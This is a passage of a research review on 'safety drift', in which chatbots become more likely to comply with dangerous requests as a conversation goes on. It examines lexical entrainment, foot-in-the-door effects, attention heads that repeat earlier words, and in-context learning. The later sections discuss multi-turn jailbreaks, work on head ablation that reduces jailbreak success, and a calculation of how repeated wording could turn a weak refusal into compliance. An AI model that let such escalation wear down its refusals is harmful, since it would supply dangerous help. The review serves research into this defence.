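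Some of the theory behind this work comes from a field with serious replication problems. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) argued that people copy each other's mannerisms because merely perceiving a behaviour makes one more likely to do it. Bargh had used the same idea to explain social priming, in which a passing cue supposedly changes how people behave towards others. In 2008, for example, Williams and Bargh reported that people who had handled a hot pack were more likely to choose a treat for a friend over one for themselves. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* later repeated the test in three laboratories and found no effect in any of them or in the combined sample of 861 participants.

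This casts little doubt on grammatical priming, which has far better support in the studies that Mahowald and colleagues pooled. But the success of the grammar experiments doesn't support claims about generosity or compliance just because both kinds of effect are called priming.

### A small request before a large one

People can also become more compliant over a series of requests without sharing any wording with the requester. Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 experiments examined the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In the first experiment, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the household products in the women's homes. They had also called some of the women three days earlier.

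| Earlier call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Caller asked for answers to a short survey, then gave it | 52.8% |
| Caller asked for answers, but only signed people up | 33.3% |
| Caller described the organisation and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22% |

In the second experiment, researchers went to people's homes and asked them to sign a petition or display a small sign about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked for permission to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden. Of the people first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those who had received one of the other three requests and fewer than 20% of those who had received none.

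Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the original paper, notes that these percentages include people who refused the small request. The effect is supposed to depend on agreement, but including those who refused makes the comparison fairer. People who agree to a small favour are probably more obliging to begin with, so counting only them would exaggerate the effect.

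Entrainment can't easily explain the result. A petition about keeping California beautiful shares little vocabulary with a request about a road safety sign, and a conceptual pact with one visitor shouldn't apply to another. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or someone new. Compliance rose in three of the four combinations, so the effect can occur even when a different person makes the second request.

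Something about having agreed to one request seems to make people more likely to agree to another. The traditional explanation is that people who do a favour start to see themselves as helpful. Gorassini and Olson tested this in 1995 and found that doing a small favour changed how some people saw themselves and made some people more willing to help, but the people whose self-image changed were not the ones who became more willing. A desire for consistency is a better-supported explanation. The same year, Cialdini, Trost and Newsom telephoned people and asked some of them three quick questions before asking them to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. Among people who scored high on a scale of preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the quick questions and 50% agreed without them. Among low scorers, the figures were 68% and 71%.

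The effect is modest on average. In the meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard and colleagues (1984) found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, which would be a gap of about 17 percentage points in agreement if half of all people agreed overall. The effect required a prosocial topic, such as a charity, and the delay between requests made no difference. Using a different scale, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, estimated the effect for prosocial requests at 0.44 standard deviations. For *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household products experiment and found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

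Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results from 14,443 people on what people do after behaving badly, which may be more relevant to safety drift. They found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. If anything, people who then had a chance to do something good tended to make up for the bad act. It isn't obvious which finding applies to a chatbot, because a user who asks for something dangerous is usually also asking for help, so the chatbot could be continuing a pattern of helping or one of behaving badly.

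Shared wording and earlier agreement are easy to confuse because ordinary conversation produces both. A suspect may admit to being in the building, then to being in the office, and then to taking the money, while sounding more and more like the interrogator. Richardson and colleagues removed what followed the confession, but any smaller admissions before it would remain in the transcripts. Neither their study nor Taylor and Thomas's separates the effect of matching from the effect of earlier concessions. Accepting a contested term may be both at once, since the bookkeeper who lets "theft" pass has converged with the detective and conceded a little. In *The Conversational Chameleon*, Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2016) tried to separate mimicry from simply having a conversation before the request, and found that each made people more likely to comply.

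### What to expect of language models

The human evidence makes it reasonable to test whether shared wording loosens a model's refusals, but not to assume that it does. There is better support for an effect of earlier agreement. If models behave like people in this respect, earlier acts of help should loosen refusals more than shared vocabulary does. In-context learning predicts the same thing, so this result wouldn't show that a model wants to be consistent. (Researchers have tried foot-in-the-door sequences on models too, with the same difficulty of interpretation.)

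In people, the effect of a small favour can last for two weeks. A chatbot that starts a new conversation with an empty transcript cannot carry such an effect over unless its software supplies notes from earlier ones. A model that became more compliant in one conversation and returned to normal in the next would therefore resemble the people in these experiments only superficially.

The effect could still be strong in models despite the weak results in people. The bookkeeper can say "theft" out of politeness and still decide not to sign a confession. A language model produces its nouns and its refusals by the same process, so wording could influence what it agrees to more directly. But safety training may have taught the model to recognise a dangerous request whatever the user calls it, in which case shared wording would matter less than it does for people.

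## Measurements of convergence in language models' replies

Language models pick up their users' wording, and on several measures they do so more than people do, so shared wording could help to explain safety drift. It is less clear whether models borrow more wording as a conversation goes on, which matters more here because drift is a change over time.

### A measure of echoing

Two speakers who both use a word often will match by accident. In 2011 Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee proposed a measure of coordination that allows for this. For speaker B replying to speaker A, and a feature t such as a particular noun, it is

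C(B→A, t) = P(reply has t | message had t) − P(reply has t)

Suppose a user sends a chatbot 100 messages, 20 of which contain "budget". The chatbot uses "budget" in 16 of its 20 replies to those messages and in 8 of its 80 other replies. That is 80% of its replies to messages containing the word and 24% of its replies overall, so its score is 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56. If it used the word equally often whether or not the user had, the score would be 0. A negative score would mean that it used the word less often when the user had used it.

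The score can't exceed 1 minus the overall rate. Almost any reply of several hundred words contains "the", so for articles the overall rate is close to 1 and the score must be close to 0, however much the chatbot copies. Comparing a score for nouns with one for function words therefore makes little sense.

### ChatGPT and its users

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied this measure to WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, and each conversation had two to ten exchanges. Blevins took the 100 most frequent nouns in each language and, where possible, kept only nouns with a synonym, so that using the word was a choice. For English, Blevins also compared WildChat with two collections of conversations between people.

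| Who is replying (English) | Nouns | Function words | Negations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 | −0.005 |
| People in technical support chats | about 0.10 | about 0.02 | about 0.01 |

ChatGPT scored higher than its users in every language. Its noun scores ranged from 0.36 in Turkish to 0.59 in Chinese, while its users' stayed between 0.11 and 0.14. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT converges far more than a person would.

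The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The bigger problem is that ChatGPT writes much more than its users do. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) analysed a later sample of WildChat, in which the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median reply 271. A reply of that length can easily repeat every noun in the user's message, but the user's next message is usually too short to repeat most of the nouns in the reply. The coordination measure subtracts each side's overall rate but doesn't control for length, so some of the threefold gap in nouns probably comes from length.

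A shared topic also inflates the noun scores, since an answer has to reuse many of the question's nouns. Restricting the list to nouns with synonyms doesn't help much, because nobody answering a programmer would replace "function" with "role".

The scores showed no consistent trend over a conversation. Blevins fitted 32 straight lines to the turn-by-turn scores, one for each combination of language, side of the conversation and kind of word. Ten slopes differed significantly from zero, four upward and six downward, when chance alone would produce one or two. On the model's side, two rose and two fell. The score for English nouns rose by 0.0084 per turn, or about 0.08 over nine turns, while the score for Chinese nouns fell more than six times as fast. Only the longer conversations have later turns, so a slope may partly reflect differences between long and short conversations.

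### The same turn, written by a person and by a model

In a fairer comparison, a person and a model answer the same message. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took 2,707 conversations from English-learning websites, film scripts and radio interviews. They let a model take over one speaker's part after the first five turns, then compared its replies with what the original speaker had said at the same points. They tested sixteen open models from the Llama and Gemma families, half of them only pretrained and half also trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

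In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model took significantly more of its words from the previous turn than the person had. In 30, the model's replies were closer in length to the previous turn than the person's were, and in 17 they repeated more of the names in that turn.

Some of the matching on function words is an artifact of how matches are counted. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers (words such as "some") than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Since only about a quarter of turns contain a quantifier, a reply without one usually matches the previous turn.

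Instruction-tuned models converged less than pretrained ones on most measures, although they repeated names more. Larger models tended to converge slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant. There is no sign here that convergence gets stronger as models improve, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest model.

Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with every turn before it. People resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's. On most measures, the models' replies likewise more closely resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced, even though the models hadn't written those turns. Names were an exception, since the models mostly repeated them from the latest turn. For safety drift, the main pattern suggests that earlier replies on the assistant's side of the transcript may matter at least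 as much as the user's wording, even if someone else wrote them.

Blevins and colleagues doubt that models converge for the same reasons as people. They suggest that pretraining on complete documents, often by a single author, teaches a model to continue a text in the style it began in.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed part of this material and partly tested the objections about length and topic. Eberstadt broke each turn down into grammar rules, such as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. All sixteen models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from a random turn in another conversation. The instruction-tuned models also reused more rules than the people they had replaced did.

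However, the instruction-tuned models' replies contained more distinct grammatical rules, which gave them more chances to match. Eberstadt therefore compared replies with the same number of distinct rules. The instruction-tuned models then had only about 60% of the pretrained models' odds of reusing a given rule. Three of the eight were indistinguishable from people, and the other five had odds 18% to 69% higher than people's. Chat models therefore seem to copy grammar somewhat more than people, but much of the apparent difference arises because their replies contain more rules.

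The effect of topic is harder to remove because, as Eberstadt points out, a random turn from another conversation differs in subject as well as in wording. The comparison with people is better because the person was answering the same message. All sixteen models still used words closer to the previous turn's than the person did. Eberstadt declines to call this convergence, since a short reply that sticks closely to the subject would also score high. A better test would compare users who describe the same problem differently, which neither WildChat study does.

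### Priming between unrelated sentences

Experimenters can get round the topic problem by choosing the sentences themselves. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) gave eight language models, the newest from 2023, one sentence and measured how it changed the probability of the next:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same form) − log P(target | prime with the other form)

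If the target is "the baker gave the lady the cake", the prime with the same form could be "the girl gave the boy the ball", and the prime with the other form could be "the girl gave the ball to the boy". In the strictest set of sentences, prime and target had no words in common, not even "the", and no closely related words.

The models resembled people in several ways. Priming was stronger when the two sentences shared a verb, and also when the prime was unexpected or used a verb in the form it usually avoids. Learning from errors may explain the effect of unexpected primes in people, but not in models with fixed weights. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up the pattern from text that people wrote. Eberstadt found something similar in the dialogues, where the difference between the real previous turn and a random one was larger for rarer grammar rules. (Rare rules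 may also go with particular topics, so this is weaker evidence.)

The models clearly differed from people in two ways. Repeating prepositions and articles strongly increased priming in the models but makes no difference in people. The models also showed more priming for "gave the lady the cake" than for "gave the cake to the lady", the reverse of the human pattern. When the sentences had no words in common, only 26–38% of the sentence sets showed priming in both directions. Part of this imbalance comes from the measure, which also counts the opening words that both versions of the target share. The imbalance shrank when Jumelet and colleagues counted only from the point where the versions differ.

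Models therefore do more than copy words, but they rely on repeated words more than people do. Jumelet and colleagues review earlier work which found that priming in models builds up over several primes and is stronger for recent ones. They also describe structural priming as a simple form of in-context learning, with the first sentence serving as the example. On that view, the entrainment and in-context learning explanations of safety drift involve the same general process.

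### Whether the similarity grows

As Blevins notes, speakers who coordinate at a constant rate can still become more alike, so a flat coordination score doesn't rule out convergence. Suppose a user introduces two new terms in every message, and the model takes up one of them and keeps using it. The rate never changes, but the two share one term after the first exchange and ten after the tenth. If the model instead echoed one new term from each message and then dropped it, the score would be just as flat, but the model wouldn't become any more similar to its user.

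Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, looked for lasting effects. They instructed 17 versions of GPT-4o to write in different styles and had them talk in pairs about what makes a day a good day. They checked whether grammar rules that one side used in the second half of a conversation had appeared in the other side's first half, and repeated the check with first halves from different conversations. The odds of a match were about 22% higher within the same conversation, compared with about 26% higher in recorded telephone calls between people. Giving every pair the same question kept the topic roughly constant, though one pair may still have talked about coffee and another about family.

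In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues followed one pair of styles through 506 conversations. The difference in grammar between the two sides shrank gradually throughout, and fastest at the start. This could have happened without either side influencing the other. Both were GPT-4o writing in an assigned style, and if that instruction had less effect as the conversation grew, both would have moved back towards GPT-4o's normal style and so towards each other. The second experiment doesn't control for this, whereas the first largely does by comparing different conversations.

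Chen and colleagues found that real users' language grew more similar to GPT-4o's during conversations, with no such trend in GPT-4o's replies. For 1,319 English conversations, they measured how much more closely each turn's function words matched the other side's previous turn than a random turn from another conversation. For the model, this margin was 0.171 in its first reply and averaged 0.068 over the next ten, with no trend. For users, it averaged 0.037 and grew by about 0.004 per turn.

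Convergence grew significantly only in the use of "I" and "you" words. Users said "I" less as the conversation went on, as people also do in telephone conversations. Since GPT-4o seldom says "I", this decline alone would bring users' language closer to the model's. Convergence did not grow in conversations about coding.

Chen and colleagues' measure should detect similarity that builds up over a conversation as well as turn-by-turn echoing, so the flat result for the model suggests that its use of function words doesn't grow steadily closer to the user's, at least over the first ten turns or so. The result doesn't show whether the model's nouns and names converge with the user's, and those are the words that matter for how a request sounds.

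Other measures give mixed results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, compared the complexity of the two sides' sentences in 7,850 English chats between people and models. On four separate measures, the two sides converged no more often than when the turns were shuffled. On a measure that combined all four, the distance between them fell steadily. However, the combined measure can count a change in one side's sentence length as a match for a change in how deeply the other side nests its clauses, which most people probably wouldn't call sounding alike.

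*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when models talk to each other for long enough, they reuse more and more wording while similarity in meaning stays flat or falls. So shared vocabulary can grow steadily without the two sides saying the same thing.

### Names in reference games

A shared name is probably the kind of convergence most relevant to refusals, because it can change how a request looks. People form agreements about names, called conceptual pacts, with particular partners. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether models do the same. In each of 45 pairs, two copies of GPT-5 took turns describing one of 20 coloured shapes for the other to pick out. The study compared these pairs with 42 pairs of people who had played nearly the same game.

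The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in almost all of them. The people got quicker, needing 3.9 turns per correct guess over the first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. By late in the session, they used about 30% as many content words as at the start. The models needed two turns throughout and kept their descriptions at about 90% of the original length. For example, a person might call a shape "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote a full description of its colour, prongs and base.

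Wang and colleagues then built artificial pairs by matching rounds in which members of two different pairs described the same shape at a similar stage. Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared vocabulary were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary in both real and artificial pairs. The models' vocabulary overlapped because they described the same shapes at length in the same way, and shared history made little difference.

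This shows that overlapping words are poor evidence of a pact. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't form one, because the overlap was already 98% and a real partner could hardly have raised it. Sessions also ended as soon as a model gave away a shape's label, so the models described a given shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. A separate count of the vocabulary each pair shared did show a modest difference between real and artificial pairs in the middle rounds.

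Other work suggests that when chat models fail to shorten their descriptions, they lack a reason to do so more than they lack the ability. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) recounts a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, in which models understood a partner's shortened names almost as well as people did but struggled to produce their own. Further training on data from human conversations made models considerably better at producing them, even though the data contained no such games.

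*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models with a reward for being understood and a penalty for long messages. Over a game with human listeners, the models' descriptions of photographs got 41% shorter, and the listeners got better at finding the right picture. When models were rewarded only for success, their messages got 7% longer. Every extra word takes a person some effort, but a chatbot has no similar pressure to be brief unless its training adds it.

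Shorter names still aren't necessarily specific to a partner, and none of these games involved a request that a model might refuse. For now, it is safer to assume that a user's term for a project primes a chatbot by appearing in the transcript than that the two have agreed on anything.

### A constant echo and a rising risk

Safety drift means that p_t, the chance that a model gives way at turn t, rises with t. A cause that stays the same from turn to turn can't produce that rise by itself. If a model echoes its user as strongly at turn two as at turn twelve, the echoing might make it more compliant, but by the same amount at both turns. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's echo was strongest in its first reply. If compliance followed the strength of the echo, the model would be easiest to persuade at the start, which is the opposite of safety drift.

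The entrainment explanation could still work if compliance depended on the total number of shared terms. If each shared term raised the odds of compliance by 10%, to use an invented figure, ten terms would multiply the odds by about 2.6, turning a 2% chance into a 5% chance, even if the model picked up terms at a constant rate. To test this, an experimenter would have to stop conversations at the same turn, with the same history of compliance, and vary only the number of terms the two sides shared.

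A model that echoes the user's words at a constant rate could also give riskier replies as those words change. Someone who begins with general chemistry and moves towards a weapon uses more dangerous vocabulary at each step, and the model will repeat some of it. In the transcript, the model's language would grow steadily more dangerous, even though only the user had escalated.

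## Experiments on the network components that repeat earlier words

A language model tends to give a higher probability to any word already in its input, whether or not the word is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment and traced it to particular components of the network. It probably accounts for some of the echoing in the dialogue studies. Researchers can switch those components off and see what changes, so the effect is easier to study than anything comparable in people.

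### A boost for any word in the input

Niu and colleagues gave models unfinished factual statements, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They then put a short text in front of the question and measured how the probability of one word from that text changed. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The averages below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one of the five trained to follow instructions.

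| Text before the question | Example | Word's probability without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.5% | 2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| One random word | "Promotion" | 0.004% | 0.36% |

The random word became about 100 times as likely, but its probability was still well under 1%. Across the five models, most of these words started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the text often made them 10 to 100 times as likely. On average, the right answer remained far more likely than the random word.

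The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Niu and colleagues compared logits with and without the extra text:

Δ = logit(word | text, question) − logit(word | question)

If one word's logit rises by Δ and the others don't change, the word's odds are multiplied by e^Δ. For random words in the instruction-trained model, Δ averaged 4.33, which corresponds to a factor of about 76.

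False statements influenced the output more than true ones. Before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the likelihood of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the likelihood of "Asia". This resembles the finding that unexpected sentence forms prime models more strongly. It might also mean that a misleading description of a project influences a model more than an accurate one, but an experiment on geography is weak evidence for that.

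Niu and colleagues say explicitly that their term implies no connection with lexical entrainment in people, and they cite Garrod and Anderson's maze study as an example of what they don't mean. The disclaimer is justified, because an unrelated "Promotion" in front of a question about mangoes doesn't come from a conversational partner, and nobody has accepted it as a name for anything. The word also appeared only once, just before the question, so the experiment can't show whether the boost grows with repetition or fades over a long conversation.

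### How an induction head works

An attention head is a component of the network that copies or combines information from earlier positions in the input. The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined by what they do with repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the process has three steps:

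1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer gives most weight to the position that holds this information about "cat", which is the position of "sat".
3. The later head raises the logit of "sat", and the model becomes more likely to write "The cat sat" again.

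The later head is the induction head. It works even on random tokens, but it needs a cue, such as the second "cat" that makes "sat" more likely. Contextual entrainment makes "Promotion" more likely without a cue, since nothing in the mango question repeats a word that came before "Promotion". If a user keeps writing "the training exercise", an induction head will make "exercise" more likely after "training", while contextual entrainment makes it a little more likely everywhere.

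The separation is less clear when the extra text is a sentence. "Bananas are white" and "They are" share the word "are", which could cue "white". Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, even describe the boost for random words as consistent with induction circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, warns that the mechanism is more complex in larger models than in the two-layer models where researchers first worked it out.

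Models can also copy a meaning without copying the words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found some heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy whole words or concepts. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A chatbot that stopped repeating a user's words might therefore still adopt the user's framing.

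### Switching off the heads

Each head adds its output to a running total that the rest of the network reads. Setting the output to zero removes that head's contribution and leaves the weights alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many for anyone to test every combination, so Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each head and trained the switches. In outline, the training looked for the settings that minimised

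logit(misleading word) − logit(right answer) + λ × (share of heads switched off).

The first two terms favour settings that make the model prefer the right answer. The last term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps the number of disabled heads small. Each switch is either on or off, so the method used a smooth approximation to determine which way to adjust it.

Niu and colleagues ran the search separately for 15 kinds of fact and found between 30 and 110 "entrainment heads" for each, or roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They found 36 for capital cities. In the intact model, adding a sentence about another country's capital raised that city's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads turned off, its rank rose only from 1,707 to 1,290.

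The model otherwise worked much as before. It could still learn to correct spelling and translate from a few examples, with accuracy down by about three percentage points at most. So in-context learning doesn't depend mainly on these heads, at least on simple tasks.

However, the search doesn't select exactly the same heads each time. Five reruns for capital cities selected 60 to 96 heads each. Any two runs had 32% to 55% of their combined heads in common, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. Other heads may be able to perform the same function.

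Switching off the heads also does more than cancel the distraction. Without the extra sentence, the intact model's logit for the correct capital was 10.76 higher than its logit for the misleading city. With the sentence present and the heads off, the gap was 13.20. The search used to select the heads favors wider gaps without limit, so some of the selected heads may have little to do with repetition.

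### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to sentences and to 26 models from seven families. They put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much likelier the model became to answer with the Paris sentence. For a sentence c of n tokens and a question q, the effect is

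E = (1/n) Σ [ log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₍<ᵢ₎) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where c₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the sentence before token i. On factual questions, E averaged 2.02 in six models, which means that each token became about 7.5 times as likely on a geometric average (e^2.02). Some of this is probably the work of induction heads, because the measure supplies the earlier words of the sentence, and these are exactly the cues an induction head needs.

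The extra sentences also made the models' answers less accurate. The six models averaged 74% accuracy with no extra sentence, 56% after a true sentence about something else and 47% after a false sentence about the subject of the question. Training to follow instructions reduced the loss of accuracy by 40% to 70%. After a false sentence, accuracy fell from 79% to 22% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 79% to 55% in the instruction-trained version.

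Liu and Chu also tested opinions, using questions from the World Values Survey. For example, a statement about wanting neighbours with the same language and customs might come before a question about the importance of family. Models that would otherwise have given a supportive answer still did so 82% of the time after a supportive statement on the other subject, and 73% after an opposing one. This modest difference is the closest these experiments come to changing a model's position as well as its wording.

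Larger models show a stronger or weaker effect depending on what the text contains. Kukreja and colleagues measured logits for single words, while Liu and Chu measured average log probability per token, so the numbers below can be compared only within a row.

| Text before the question | Response measured | Models | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | The same word | Cerebras-GPT, 0.1 to 13 billion parameters | 0.82 | 1.97 |
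| False statement | The false answer | Cerebras-GPT, 0.1 to 13 billion | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Supportive opinion | The same sentence | Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion | 3.91 | 3.35 |
| Supportive opinion | A supportive answer on the new subject | Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Larger models were somewhat less likely to repeat a whole sentence. The two studies' results differ for false statements, since Liu and Chu found that the influence of such statements rose slightly with model size. The difference may come from measuring sentences instead of words, or from the older models that Kukreja and colleagues used, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

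The last row may matter more for safety drift. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic and style and depend less on repeating its words. If so, a user's framing could influence models more as they grow, even as exact repetition influences them less. But the largest model in either study has 72 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the leading chatbots is guesswork.

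### Whether different kinds of fact use the same heads

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a kind of fact, with some overlap. If they were entirely specific, we could learn little about conversation from heads that repeat city names. Liu and Chu therefore ran 16 separate searches in each of six models and called a head "shared" if at least half the searches switched it off.

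| Heads switched off | Remaining sentence effect |
|---|---|
| None | 2.02 |
| Random heads, as many as the shared ones | 2.01 |
| Shared heads (2% to 4% of all heads) | 1.11 |
| Heads found for that kind of fact | 0.05 |

Switching off the shared heads removed only about half of contextual entrainment in Liu and Chu's experiments, although they write that 2% to 4% of heads control it. Removing the rest required switching off heads specific to each kind of fact. Accuracy on questions with no extra sentence fell by 6.8 points with the specific heads off and by 2.3 points with the shared heads off.

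Zheng and Shi (2026) looked at the overlap more closely in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", covering 19 kinds of relation, from capitals to the parts of objects. For each relation they selected the 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best restored the right answer, and another 80 from a mixture of all the relations.

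On average, a single-relation set contained about 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search, when chance would give about 6. Of those 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set, but this is much weaker evidence of overlap because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them.

Zheng and Shi's removal experiments support the same conclusion. They used a score where 1 means that switching off the heads exactly undid the harm from the misleading sentence. The mixed set scored 1.46 on average and the single-relation sets 1.40, so switching off either kind more than undid the harm, as in the earlier work. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected scored 0.08. A set found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar relations and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that models have a common core of heads plus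 parts that depend on the kind of fact.

This result can be reconciled with Liu and Chu's halving. The mixed set of 80 heads is nearly 8% of the model's total, and the score was 0.72 with only the top 40, about 4%. Both studies therefore support a shared core of heads that accounts for a substantial part of performance. Zheng and Shi's core may include some induction heads, because the repeated sentence frames in their prompts give those heads a cue. Neither study tested whether the same heads repeat a user's terms in a conversation.

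### What a hundredfold boost could do to a refusal

As an illustration with invented starting figures, suppose a chatbot has a 0.001 chance of opening its reply with a word that leads into compliance, such as "Sure", and that repetition multiplies the odds of that word by 100. The odds rise from about 0.001 to about 0.1, which gives a new probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

| Chance of a compliant opening | After odds × 10 | After odds × 100 |
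|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Word repetition alone would have little effect on a firm refusal, but it could turn a weak one into compliance. Even with a 9% chance of complying, the chatbot refuses about ten times in eleven.

The calculation overstates the effect of entrainment on compliance, because entrainment boosts words already in the input, and a user's name for a project is rarely the first word of a compliant reply. "I can't help with this exercise" repeats the user's term just as well as "Here is the exercise". Words like "Sure" mostly enter the transcript when the assistant agrees to earlier requests, and in-context learning also predicts more compliance after such agreement. If the assistant has refused before, the transcript also contains the opening words of a refusal, and an equal boost to both openings leaves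 the odds between them unchanged.

Safety drift also requires the effect to grow over the conversation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives a hint of such growth. It reports that switching off induction heads hurt a model's predictions increasingly towards the end of a 4,096-token text. This may simply be because copying becomes more useful when there is more to copy. The experiment also measured general prediction, not refusals.

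### A direct test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured how switching off entrainment heads during a multi-turn jailbreak affects refusals. The closest work shows that such an experiment is feasible. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that disabling certain heads that favour continuing the text made a single-prompt jailbreak less successful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that switching off carefully chosen heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved normal behaviour, while weakening them had small and inconsistent effects. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that disabling 3% of the heads that suppress refusals in reasoning models was enough to bring harmful outputs below 10%.

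All three studies chose heads for their effect on harmful output or refusal, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed that behavior. Entrainment heads would be a fairer test because researchers can find them with harmless questions about cities and fruit. They could then replay the same recorded conversations to a model with all its heads on, with the entrainment heads off, and with an equal number of random heads off. If repeated words cause safety drift, switching off the entrainment heads should restore refusals late in the conversation but have little effect on how the model responds to the same requests at the start.

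Such a test could also help separate entrainment from in-context learning, which is otherwise very difficult. When Niu and colleagues removed the entrainment heads, models mostly kept their ability to do simple learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that this ability depends more on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, than on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same in three more models. If refusals still loosened with the entrainment heads off, in-context learning would look like the better explanation.

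The experimenters would need to check that the model had stopped echoing the user's terms, since attention heads identified in tests on facts might not control this echoing, and other heads might take over. They would also need to check that the model could still answer questions about earlier turns, because a model that could no longer use the conversation would probably refuse as it did at the start, whatever had caused the drift. If the model stopped echoing but its refusals still loosened, that would rule out exact repetition as the cause, but the model might still have accepted the user's framing in its own words.

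## In-context learning as the alternative explanation

The in-context learning explanation attributes safety drift to how the assistant has behaved so far, so it doesn't require any shared vocabulary. Language models learn to predict text by both careful and reckless writers, and the earlier part of a document is usually a good guide to how its writer will continue.

### Inferring a character from a transcript

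In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference, in which each new piece of evidence changes the odds of one hypothesis against another. Suppose a transcript could come from only two characters: a complying assistant, C, which tends to grant dangerous requests, and a refusing assistant, R, which tends to turn them down. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | transcript) / P(R | transcript) = P(C) / P(R) × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

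P(C) / P(R) is the prior odds, before the transcript contains any examples. Safety training should make these odds very low. Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio of exchange i, which is the probability of that exchange if the assistant is C divided by its probability if the assistant is R. The claim is only that the network's output changes as if it contained two characters and worked through this formula.

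For example, suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999 and each act of compliance is twice as likely from C as from R.

| Examples of compliance | Probability of C if every example counts fully | Probability of C if later examples count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.9% |
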